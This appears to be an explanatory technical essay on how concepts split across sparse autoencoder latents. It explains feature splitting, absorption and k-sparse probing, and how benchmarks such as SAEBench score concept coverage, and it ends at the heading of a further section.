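# Crediting a concept to a group of sparse autoencoder latents

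## How one concept ends up in several latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activations from a few active units out of a large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because a model's own neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. SAE units tend to be more specific. One in the paper fires mostly on Arabic script, and another mostly on DNA sequences.

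To check whether a sparse autoencoder has learned a concept, people usually look for a single latent that matches it. Some concepts have no such latent. For example, an autoencoder may have no latent for mathematics but have separate ones for algebra, geometry and statistics. Anyone counting learned concepts must then decide whether to include mathematics, and a sensible decision depends on how the concept split across latents.

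### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The input is an activation vector *a*, the list of *n* numbers that a model holds at one point of its computation, for instance after reading one token (a word or a piece of a word). The first half of the network, the encoder, turns it into *m* new numbers:

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix with one row for each unit, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The units are the *latents*, and a latent fires on an input when its entry in f is above zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction d in the space of activations and adds the directions up, each in proportion to how strongly its latent fires:

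â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses this form of the network and fixes every decoder direction at length one. The latents together make up the *dictionary*, and their number m is its *width*, which is usually larger than n, often many times larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons.

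Training adjusts all of this to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures how far the output is from the input. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is total latent activity weighted by λ, and it keeps most latents at zero on most inputs. Some designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active latents. Training uses no labels, so a latent comes to match a human concept only if tracking that concept helps reconstruct activations with little latent activity.

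Much of the literature uses "feature" for both a latent and the thing inside the model that the latent should pick up. The two need separate names here because the difficulty is that they do not always correspond one to one.

### Checking a dictionary against a list of concepts

A concept here is a named property that an input either has or lacks. Checking for one requires labeled inputs. Arabic script can be labeled automatically from character codes, but someone has to look at photographs to label a bird's plumage. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The simplest check applies this definition to one latent at a time, comparing the inputs on which the latent fires with the inputs that carry the label.

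Let TP be the number of positive inputs on which the latent fires, FP the number of negative inputs on which it fires, and FN the number of positive inputs on which it stays silent. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- example recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × example recall / (precision + example recall)

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and example recall is the share of the concept's positive inputs on which the latent fires. F1 combines the two and is low whenever either is low. In the data of Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fires, a precision of 0.81. That figure counts any activation above zero as firing. Among the latent's weakest activations, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, while above an activation of 5 the share is 98%. The score therefore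 depends on the cut-off for firing, even when the concept and the latent stay the same.

A different quantity describes the dictionary as a whole:

- concept recall = concepts on the list that the dictionary is judged to contain / all concepts on the list

Concept recall, also called *coverage*, counts the concepts judged present by some rule, typically that at least one latent reaches a certain F1. It is a different measure from example recall, which counts inputs for one concept and one latent.

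Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences that mention two people, repeat one of the names and call for the other. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to" with "Mary". Their data used 216 names. For each name, they looked for a latent that tracked it as the name to be supplied and a latent that tracked it as the repeated name, using an F1 threshold of 0.5. At one place in the model, their dictionaries had latents for almost all the names as the name to be supplied, but for at most 22 as the repeated name, even though they varied the width and the penalty over a wide range. Concept recall was therefore close to 1 for names to be supplied and about 0.1 at best for repeated names.

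A concept recall figure is hard to interpret without its F1 threshold. A latent with perfect precision reaches an F1 of 0.5 when it fires on only a third of the positive inputs, so at that threshold a dictionary can score full concept recall with latents that each miss most of their concept. When Makelov and colleagues imitated the imbalance between the two roles in a toy model, the gap shrank as they lowered the threshold and eventually disappeared.

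Returning to mathematics with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are mathematical. An algebra latent fires on 40 of them and on 2 other passages, a geometry latent on a different 30 and 1 other, and a statistics latent on a further 25 and 2 others. All three have a precision above 0.9, but their example recall is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, and the best F1 among them is 0.56. If the threshold is an F1 of 0.7, the dictionary would be judged not to contain mathematics. If the three latents are instead treated as a single unit that fires whenever any of them does, that unit catches 95 of the 100 passages with 5 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.95, so the same dictionary would be judged to contain mathematics.

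### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues observed such cases in 2023 and called the pattern *feature splitting*. They trained dictionaries of increasing width on the activations of a one-layer language model and found that concepts with one latent in a narrow dictionary had several in a wider one. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. At a width of 512, one latent covers base64 and seems to fire on every token of such strings. There are three base64 latents at a width of 4,096 and many more at 16,384.

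The three latents at the middle width respond to different things. One responds more to letters and another to digits. Separating out digits helps predict the next token because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. A lone digit is therefore a sign that the next token is something else, and the digit latent gives less support to digits as the continuation. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that one token it responds to strongly, "ICAgICAg", decodes to six spaces. They concluded that the latent fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Other latents reported to have no discernible meaning may also follow a rule that hasn't been found.

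Split latents can also affect the model's predictions differently. At width 512, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose makes generic nouns such as "theorem" more likely as the next word. At width 16,384, a machine-learning version of it favours "dataset" and "classifier", and a version for abstract algebra favours "subgroup". One of the wider dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", in different contexts. The decoder directions of these related latents lie close together. Some latents of a narrow dictionary split on the way to a wider one, but others merge, so one cannot always find the lost general latent by going back to a smaller dictionary and tracing which latents it split into.

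Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover and smaller dictionaries summarize. A competing view is that the model's own features are general, and that the training objective combines them into the specific latents. The objective does give such combinations an advantage.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards narrow latents

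A model might represent the word "the" in a mathematical text as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for "the" and one for "mathematics", each at strength 1. Two general latents, one for each direction, can reconstruct this activation with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent whose decoder points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct it just as well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The compound latent therefore reduces the penalty by roughly 30% each time "the" appears in a mathematical text.

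This saving may not be worthwhile in a narrow dictionary, because a latent used for a compound is unavailable for another feature, and a feature with no latent adds to the reconstruction error. A wider dictionary has more latents available, so it can use some for common combinations. At the extreme, a dictionary would have one latent for every distinct activation and none for any general concept. It could reconstruct each input perfectly from a single active latent, if the encoder kept the neighbouring latents silent.

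Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved a related result for concepts that form a hierarchy. Take a parent concept with direction p and a child concept with direction q, again at right angles and of length one, where the child never occurs without the parent ("short" always starts with S). Choose a number δ between 0 and 1 and set up two latents. The first has encoder p − δq and decoder p. The second has encoder q and decoder q + δp. When only the parent is present, the first latent fires at 1, the second stays at 0, and the output is p, as it should be. When both are present, the first fires at 1 − δ and the second at 1, and the output is

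(1 − δ)p + (q + δp) = p + q

which is again exact. Reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ. The average penalty is

P(parent alone) + P(both) × (2 − δ)

and this falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 1 it is at its lowest, and the parent's latent is then completely silent whenever the child is present. With a parent on 25% of inputs and a child on 5%, the rates in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the penalty goes from 0.30 down to 0.25.

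The proof compares solutions only within one hand-picked family of weights, and it lets the second decoder direction grow longer than one. If that length is held at one, the second latent fires more strongly, at √(1 + δ²), but total activation still falls as δ rises to 1. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a solution, but in the paper's toy model it did. A sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly, but when one feature was made the child of another, the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child.

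### Five ways of dividing a concept

Feature splitting takes several forms. In the usual example, a concept splits into parts that are easy to name, such as algebra and geometry, but other forms produce different kinds of parts. A rule that correctly groups a concept's latents in one case can fail badly in another.

The easy case is a **partition into meaningful parts**. For example, base64 text can have separate latents for letters and digits, and Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L. Each part has high precision for the whole concept but limited example recall. The parts hardly overlap, so their recall adds up, and a group that fires when any member fires recovers the concept. Someone could assemble this group from descriptions of the latents, without any labels.

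Latents can also divide a concept into a **partition with no visible meaning**, in which each latent covers part of the concept but has no readable description. Makelov and colleagues found one in the sentences about Mary and John. The name to be supplied can be the first or second name in the sentence, so two latents would be enough to represent its position. Their sparse autoencoders consistently used ten or more. Each of these latents fires on a small subset of the sentences that share a position. The subsets mostly do not overlap, and Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in them. At the same place in the model, the dictionaries had few latents for the repeated names, although the latents used for position could in principle have represented names.

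Overfitting is an obvious possible cause of the splitting, since these dictionaries were trained on only 20,000 sentences and may have learned quirks of that sample. Makelov and colleagues tested for it by retraining from a different random start and by training on a different dataset. Both times, the new position latents resembled the old ones more than chance would predict. They conclude that overfitting is not the sole cause. The evidence supports this limited conclusion, but overfitting could still account for a fair amount of the splitting.

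Their other argument uses a toy model in which overfitting cannot explain the splitting. The data are two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, far enough apart to be distinguished more than 95% of the time. A sparse autoencoder with just two latents learns one for each cloud, for a suitable range of λ. Makelov and colleagues then built a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 latents, with directions drawn at random from a scaled-down copy of the same two clouds, and estimated its loss for unlimited data. This loss was lower than that of the best two-latent solution at every value of λ they tried. When they trained sparse autoencoders with many latents on these data, those autoencoders also ended up using many of their latents. The likely reason is that a large set of directions can reconstruct part of the scatter around each centre, while two directions cannot. If so, a concept may be split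 among several latents without having hidden sub-concepts, just because it varies internally and the dictionary has more latents than it needs.

Makelov and colleagues note that the splitting does not necessarily mean that the autoencoder failed, because an optimal sparse description of the model's internal states may not include the position attribute. They also show that the model represents position in a simple form. They averaged the activations for each value of each attribute to build a dictionary from labels, with one direction per value. When they swapped one position direction for the other, the model's output matched that of a true change of position more than 80% of the time. The model can therefore have a usable direction for position even when the sparse code with the lowest loss has no latent for it, so a missing latent is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

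The split latents still carry the position information in some form. Makelov and colleagues could also edit position through the latents of the sparse autoencoders they had trained on these sentences, although this took more changes than the single exchange. In the main version of that test, the procedure made a fresh choice of which latents to alter for each sentence. The test therefore shows that a few latents carry the position information for any one sentence, but leaves open whether a short fixed list would work for all sentences.

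The hierarchy argument predicts **a general latent with exceptions**, which Chanin and colleagues call *absorption*. Their standard case is a latent for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. In earlier data from Bricken and colleagues, the Arabic latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. In such cases, the general latent still captures most of the concept and may well pass the bar by itself. Covering the exceptions requires adding specific latents, possibly one for each exception, and each adds very little example recall.

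There is a trap in doing so. A latent for "short" has perfect precision for "starts with S" simply because of how the word is spelled. It would have it even if the latent carried no information about spelling. Firing patterns and labels alone therefore cannot separate a latent that has absorbed part of a concept from one that merely responds to something which happens to imply it. (Chanin and colleagues settled the matter for "short" by intervening on the model.)

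Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary in their toy model, the parent's latent fired at 1.00 on a typical input with the parent alone and at 0.22 when the child was also present. With the child present and the parent at three quarters of its usual strength, the latent did not fire. Whether the 0.22 activation counts towards example recall depends on the cut-off.

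A fourth possibility is that **near-duplicate latents tile a feature** that is not a single direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) study the months of the year in the language model Mistral-7B. The activations for the twelve names form a ring, which no single direction can represent, and pushing an activation along the ring changes which month the model predicts. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months, and the 12 that contribute most to the ring account for only 28% of the activation.

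They prove a lower bound on the number of latents that such a feature needs. Suppose the feature fills a space of d dimensions, its activations have length t, at most s latents may be active at once, and the reconstruction may miss by at most ε. If s is smaller than d, the dictionary needs at least

C × (t/ε)^((d − s)/s)

decoder directions, where C does not depend on ε. With two dimensions and one active latent the exponent is 1, and halving the permitted error doubles the bound. With three dimensions and one active latent it quadruples. The bound assumes that the feature takes every direction within at least some small region of its space. Twelve separate points on a ring do not strictly meet that condition, so the months illustrate the theorem rather than fall under it.

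If s is at least d, then d latents suffice and geometry no longer forces a split. The penalty still encourages one. Take an input of length 1 that lies halfway between two decoder directions at right angles. To rebuild it the two latents must fire at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41, while an extra latent that points straight at the input would cost 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding directions of this kind lowers the loss even when the existing ones already span the space. Their result holds for the penalty in the loss above, with the best possible activations for each input, and they do not claim it for designs that cap the number of active latents. (They go on to propose dictionaries that give each feature a whole subspace.)

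Neighbouring latents in a tiling like this can respond to much the same inputs, unlike the parts of a clean partition. Adding a second tile next to the first may therefore add almost no example recall, and catching every month takes tiles from all around the ring. But the tiles resemble one another, so there is some hope of finding them without labels.

The last case, **composition**, is the reverse, because the concept is narrower than the latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to labels from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, such as "has breast pattern: striped". A dictionary might have a latent for stripes and a latent for the breast of a bird, but none for the two together. Suppose that 50 photographs out of 1,000 show a striped breast, and that the stripes latent fires on 200 photographs, the breast latent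 on 600, and both on 120, including all of the 50. A group that fires when either latent fires has perfect example recall but a precision of 7%. Requiring both to fire, as the concept does, raises precision to 42%. The group is still wrong about a bird with striped wings and a plain breast, because the two latents firing on the same picture doesn't show which part of the bird is striped.

Labeling problems also make scores on such concepts less reliable. Among the images that the matched latent retrieved for the striped breast, one showed the pattern only in part and another was plainly mislabeled, so the measured precision understated the latent's accuracy.

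### Whether a divided concept counts as covered

Under the strict rule, which requires one latent to track the whole concept, a dictionary can lose credit for a concept when it is made wider. At a width of 512, base64 has its own latent. At 4,096, three latents share it, and if none of them fires on enough base64 strings to meet the threshold, base64 no longer counts as covered. Yet the wider dictionary distinguishes kinds of base64 string that the narrower one lumps together, so it makes no sense to say it has lost the concept. This is the best reason for crediting several latents jointly.

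A hypothetical dictionary shows why crediting a concept to a group of latents calls for caution. The worst outcome Makelov and colleagues describe for their sentences is a dictionary with one latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of the two names and the position. Each latent would have perfect precision for its position but almost no example recall, and nobody would want to say that such a dictionary represents position. But a group that fires when any of the right 46,000 or so latents fires would track position without error. Other groups from the same dictionary would track any other property that depends only on the names and their order, including properties that nobody has thought of and the model never uses.

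Matching three latents to mathematics seems fair, but matching 46,000 to position does not. When several latents track a concept together but none tracks it alone, we can't say whether the concept is covered until we decide how many latents may share the credit and how to choose them.

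## Probes restricted to k latents

A common way to choose the group is to set a maximum size k and use labeled data to pick the latents. A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from the activations of at most k latents. If it predicts well on new inputs, researchers credit the concept to those latents as a group. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed the method to locate concepts among the neurons of language models. Other researchers later applied it to sparse autoencoders with few changes.

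### How the procedure works

The researcher starts with inputs labeled for one concept and splits them into a training set and a test set. Each input is represented as a row of numbers, one per latent. If the concept is a property of a token, the row holds the latents' activations on that token. If it is a property of a whole text, such as its language, the researcher averages each latent's activations over the tokens or takes their maximum.

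Averaging activations over tokens weakens the result because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a unit for French nouns then looks the same as a unit for French. Averaging can also hide that a concept is split between latents. The letter and digit latents for base64 fire on different tokens, but almost any long base64 string contains both, so over whole strings either latent could look like a general base64 latent.

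A probe's score also depends on the choice of negative examples. If the concept is "politician" and the negatives are random tokens, a unit for people in general will score well, because few random tokens refer to people who are not politicians. If the data contain only people's names, the probe can't distinguish a unit for politicians from one for anything political. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet less than half of its activations were on such titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score.

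The next step is to select k latents. Trying every group is out of the question, since there are about 10¹⁹ ways to choose 5 latents from 16,384. Researchers therefore rank the latents by some score and keep the top k. The simplest score is the difference in class means:

sᵢ = | average of fᵢ over positive inputs − average of fᵢ over negative inputs |

Ranking latents this way takes little compute, but it scores each latent separately. Suppose a concept has 100 positive inputs. One latent fires on 60 of them, a near-duplicate fires on 58 of the same 60, and a third latent fires on the other 40, all equally strongly and never on a negative input. The near-duplicate ranks second, so a group of two misses 40 inputs, although the first and third latents together would cover all 100. The score also favors strong activations. A latent that fires at 50 on a tenth of the positive inputs averages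 5 across all of them, so it ranks above a latent that fires at 2 on nine tenths of them, which averages 1.8.

The main alternative is to train a logistic regression on all the latents at once with an L1 penalty, a term added to the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the researcher keeps the k latents with the largest remaining weights. Because the weights are fitted together, the near-duplicate in the example would usually get little weight, as it adds almost no information beyond the first latent.

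Gurnee and colleagues add two more elaborate methods. One trains a probe, keeps the units with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with a smaller k each time. The other is an exact search that finds the provably best group, but it is feasible only for small k. Without the exact search, a poor score could mean either that no good group exists or that the ranking missed it. Both methods first discard units with a small difference in class means, so the exact search guarantees the best group only among the remaining units.

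After choosing the k latents, the researcher fits a new logistic regression on them alone and scores it on the test set. The test set is essential because the researcher has already used the training labels both to select the latents and to fit their weights.

### What the fitted classifier can express

Write f₁ to fₖ for the activations of the chosen latents. The probe is

P(concept present) = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ − θ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

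The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the probe predicts that the concept is present whenever the weighted sum exceeds θ. Training sets the k weights and the threshold θ.

With one latent and a positive weight, the probe counts the latent as firing only when its activation is above θ/w₁, rather than whenever it is above zero. The Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues has many weak activations on text that isn't Arabic. A probe could ignore these to raise its precision, but this would lower example recall somewhat.

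The weights and threshold determine how two or more latents combine. For example, two latents might each be either off (0) or on (1), with weight 1. The probe then predicts the concept when either latent is on if θ is 0.5, but only when both are on if θ is 1.5. It can therefore represent a concept divided into parts, like base64, or a concept narrower than its latents, like the striped breast in the bird photographs. With graded activations, two latents can also trigger the probe together when each is too weak to trigger it alone.

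Negative weights let a latent count against the concept. This can be reasonable, since a latent for computer code minus a latent for JavaScript is a fair detector of code in other languages. But negative weights can also let a probe earn credit for a concept that has no latent. Suppose a test set contains files in five programming languages, and the dictionary has a clean latent for each of four but nothing that responds to the fifth. A probe with k = 4, four negative weights and a negative θ would score perfectly on the fifth language by predicting it whenever none of the four latents fires. The ranking step doesn't prevent this if it uses the absolute difference in class means, because a latent that is inactive on the positive inputs and active on many negative ones can still rank high.

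### From neurons to dictionaries

To find out how many neurons a model uses for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They lowered k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1 and measured how far the F1 score fell. They used F1 because the positive class matters most in these tasks. The number of neurons needed fell with model size for some concepts, such as programming languages, but hardly changed for others, such as parts of speech.

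They also describe an opposing effect that resembles feature splitting. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A probe with a small k would then score worse on the larger model, although that model makes finer distinctions.

A probe on several neurons can score well for very different reasons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to many unrelated phrases, including "social security". The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations they observed. The model stores the phrase in *superposition*, which means that it represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons for different concepts. For the concept "athlete", they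 instead found neurons for particular sports, which a probe could combine into a general detector. A concept such as "living female soccer player" might be represented by three neurons being active together, one each for living people, women and soccer.

A probe with k = 3 could do well in all of these cases while k = 1 does badly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together. If the concept is a union of parts, only one of the neurons should be active on each positive input, whereas in superposition several are. The check can't distinguish overlaps from superposition, because the neurons are active together in both. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition, so the "social security" case may be rarer among their latents. Even so, a score that rises with k is not enough to show that a concept has split into parts.

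Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the ranking problem by allowing only one latent. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and language, and for each task fitted a separate probe to every latent in the dictionary and kept the best. In the notation above, the score for a task is

min over i, w, θ of −E[ y log σ(wzᵢ − θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ − θ)) ]

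Here y is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs. The expression in the middle is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The loss measures how well the probe fits, so deciding whether a concept counts as covered would require a separate rule.

Two details make this test more lenient than it looks. The weight w may be negative, so a latent that is reliably low when the concept is present gets as much credit as one that is reliably high. Also, zᵢ is the latent's value before the autoencoder sets all but the largest values to zero, so the probe can use differences between inputs on which the latent never fires.

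In GPT-2 Small, the scores generally improved as Gao and colleagues made their dictionaries wider, even though feature splitting should lower scores on a one-latent test. On these 61 tasks, wider dictionaries seem to have gained more by finding latents that narrower ones lacked or blurred than they lost by splitting concepts. The scores also improved over the course of training, which used no labels. Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy and note that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A dictionary will score better if it happens to divide concepts at the same level of detail as the people who wrote the task list.

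Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included k-sparse probing in a benchmark of eight measures and ran it on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Their 35 probing tasks, drawn from five datasets, are to predict the profession in a short biography, the product category or sentiment of a review, the topic of a news article, the language of a document or the programming language of a file. For each task they take 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut them to 128 tokens and average each latent over the tokens. They then rank the latents by difference in class means and fit the logistic regression. They chose this ranking because Gurnee and colleagues had found it about as good as more complex ones. A later variant of the probing test has 113 tasks.

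Karvonen and colleagues run the test with k = 1, 2 and 5. They concentrate on k = 1 because a single latent for each concept is ideal for a human reader, although a model may well spread a concept over several. k = 1 is also preferable here because each task sets one class against the others in a set of at most five, as in the programming language example, so a probe with k = 5 could identify a class by elimination.

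Scores differed little across dictionary designs, widths and levels of sparsity. All the sparse autoencoders did much better than probes that read k raw coordinates of the model's activation vector, which reached 0.65 in the main layer studied. The best one-latent scores came from plain ReLU dictionaries with 65,000 latents, of which more than 200 were active at a time. Other designs beat the ReLU dictionaries on five of the eight measures, so a high probing score is weak evidence that a dictionary is good in other respects.

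The choice of k also depends on what the group is for. The benchmark uses one latent to detect a concept, but two of its other tests set a concept's latents to zero and check whether the concept disappears from the autoencoder's output. These tests use groups of 5 to 500 latents, because any latent left active may still carry the concept. Karvonen and colleagues focus on groups of 20, which they consider a practical size for manual analysis.

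| Work | What the probe predicts | Values of k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | over 100 concepts, from neurons | 1 to 256 | F1 |
| Gao and colleagues | 61 classification tasks | 1 | cross-entropy loss |
| Chanin and colleagues | first letter of a token | 1 to 15 | F1 |
| Karvonen and colleagues, probing test | 35 classification tasks | 1, 2 and 5 | accuracy |
| Karvonen and colleagues, splitting test | first letter of a token | up to 10 | rise in F1 |

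### The first-letter study

The remaining rows of the table concern a task whose labels are unusually clean because spelling determines them. Chanin and colleagues asked which latents represent the first letter of a token. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for it, in widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation at the new word and used 80% of the tokens for training and 20% for testing.

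For each of the 26 letters, they trained a *dense probe*, a logistic regression that reads the whole activation vector, and then looked for the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. Selecting the latent with a one-latent sparse probe gave nearly identical results, so the outcome doesn't depend much on the search method. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out.

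None of the dictionaries matched the dense probes in average F1. The layer 3 latent for "starts with S", one of the better-studied latents, has an F1 of 0.81. It misses the token "short", but the dense probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is present in the activation.

First-letter latents tend to have high precision and low example recall in dictionaries where few latents are active on each token, and low precision and high example recall where many are active. Average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. No single setting is best for every letter, though, because rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries.

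Chanin and colleagues then allowed more latents, to see whether the shortfall came from splitting. They trained an L1-penalized probe on all latents, with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, and kept the k latents with the largest weights, for k from 1 to 15. In one dictionary for the model's first layer, the F1 for L rose by about 0.08 with the second latent and by less than 0.01 with each one after that. For N, no added latent raised it by as much as 0.01. The two L latents are the upper-case and lower-case pair mentioned earlier, so the jump in F1 here corresponds to a division that people can recognize.

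A rise of 0.08 is small for a split in two. If a concept splits into equal halves, each with its own perfectly precise latent, adding the second latent raises the F1 from 0.67 to 1. So the two L latents probably cover very unequal shares of the tokens, or else overlap. Thirteen small steps of just under 0.01 could add up to almost 0.13, more than the jump that counts as the split. Absorption would produce many small gains like these, since a latent for one word can only recover that word.

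### The 0.03 rule

On the basis of such curves, Chanin and colleagues proposed a rule for counting splits. The best single latent always counts. The next latent counts as a further part of the concept if

F1(k + 1) − F1(k) > 0.03

They picked 0.03 after looking at cases like the letter L, where a split raised the F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, and they report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. Karvonen and colleagues adopted the same threshold for their benchmark and set the largest k to 10. They use the term *main latents* for the latents that pass the threshold for a letter.

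The evidence for the threshold comes from first letters, where a typical curve has either one clear jump or none. The definition of F1 shows how the rule would treat other kinds of division. Suppose a group covers all of a concept's positive inputs except a share s, and one more latent would cover exactly that share, with no false alarms from the group or the new latent. Adding the latent raises F1 from 2(1 − s)/(2 − s) to 1, a gain of s/(2 − s). This gain exceeds 0.03 only if s is above roughly 0.058, so a latent that covers the last 5% of a concept's positive inputs would not be counted as part of the group.

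A concept can also be divided too finely for the rule to notice. Let N latents cover equal and separate shares of a concept, again with perfect precision. One of them has an F1 of 2/(N + 1) and two have an F1 of 4/(N + 2), so the second latent adds

2N / ((N + 1)(N + 2))

If a concept is split into 64 equal parts, adding a second latent raises F1 by only 0.0298, so the rule finds no split and leaves a single main latent with an F1 of about 0.03. With 20 parts, each of the first ten latents passes, but the cap of 10 then stops the count with half of the concept still missing and an F1 of 0.67. Such a cap might matter in practice, since Makelov and colleagues found ten or more position latents where two would have been enough.

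The rule can also fail because of how the latents are ranked. In the earlier example with the near-duplicate, the second-ranked latent adds nothing, but the third raises the F1 from 0.75 to 1. Someone who stops at the first small gain in F1 would wrongly conclude that the concept has not split.

### How the main latents decide what counts as absorption

The number of splits matters mainly because Chanin and colleagues use the result to measure absorption. They must decide which latents should represent a letter before they can say that those latents failed to do so and others took their place.

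They examine tokens on which all the main latents are silent but the dense probe gives the right letter. For up to 200 of these tokens per letter, they estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the right letter. They count an absorption when the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the direction of the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the dense probe's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The *absorption rate* is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the dense probe gets right.

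The token "short" shows why Chanin and colleagues require an intervention. The latent for "short" has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's answer far more than setting any other latent to zero. That effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction before zeroing it. The "short" latent therefore carried the spelling information in place of the main latent, and the model used that information to answer.

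Adding a latent to the main set can only lower the absorption rate, because every token on which the new latent fires drops out of the count. The 0.03 rule therefore separates splitting from absorption by the size of the gain in F1. In the paper's toy model, the parent's latent misses the fifth of the parent's inputs that also contain the child, so its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89. Adding the child's latent raises F1 by 0.11, to 1, so the rule would make it a main latent and the measured absorption would be zero. The rule works better for letters because the exceptions there are often single words, each far too small a share of the inputs to raise F1 by 0.03.

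Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure but kept its dependence on the main latents. They had two reasons for the change. In the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, the model has already copied the spelling information to the position where it will answer, so interventions at the original word no longer have any effect. And the older measure misses cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed part. Their version compares contributions along the dense probe's direction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents on a given token and A the total from all other latents that count as absorbing. If the dense probe is right about the token and M falls short of what the activation itself contains in that direction, the score is

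A / (A + M)

and otherwise, in general, it is zero. The benchmark averages this over all the tokens that the dense probe gets right. The definition allows for a minimum similarity to the probe, a minimum share of the contribution and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the published settings make all of these limits inactive. Any latent outside the main set that fires and points even slightly in the probe's direction adds to A.

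For example, the activation for a token that starts with an upper-case L might contain 8, with 6 contributed by the upper-case latent, 0 by the lower-case latent and 2 by other latents in total. If both L latents are in the main set, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. If the upper-case latent had just missed the threshold, its 6 would move from M to A and the score would be 1, even though the dictionary and everything the model does with it would be the same.

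Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption on the benchmark gets worse as dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents in every design they tested, though only slightly in *Matryoshka* autoencoders, whose first latents must reconstruct the input without the rest. Some of this trend may be genuine, since the original study also found more absorption in wider dictionaries. But a wider dictionary can also split a concept into more, smaller parts, and any part too small to pass the 0.03 rule adds to the absorption score. The published averages do not separate the two effects.

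Researchers already use these measures to design new dictionaries. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the opposite fault to absorption, in which a dictionary with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features into the same latent. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but are prone to this mixing, because their first latents amount to a very narrow dictionary. The researchers varied how much the narrow levels count in training and compared the results on the benchmark's splitting, absorption and probing measures, with ten training runs for each setting. They added a one-latent probing test for parts of speech, reasoning that such general concepts should appear among the first latents. Matryoshka autoencoders that gave each level about three quarters of the weight of the next wider one did better on splitting and probing than either standard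 autoencoders or ordinary Matryoshka ones.

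## Unions of latents chosen to fit a concept

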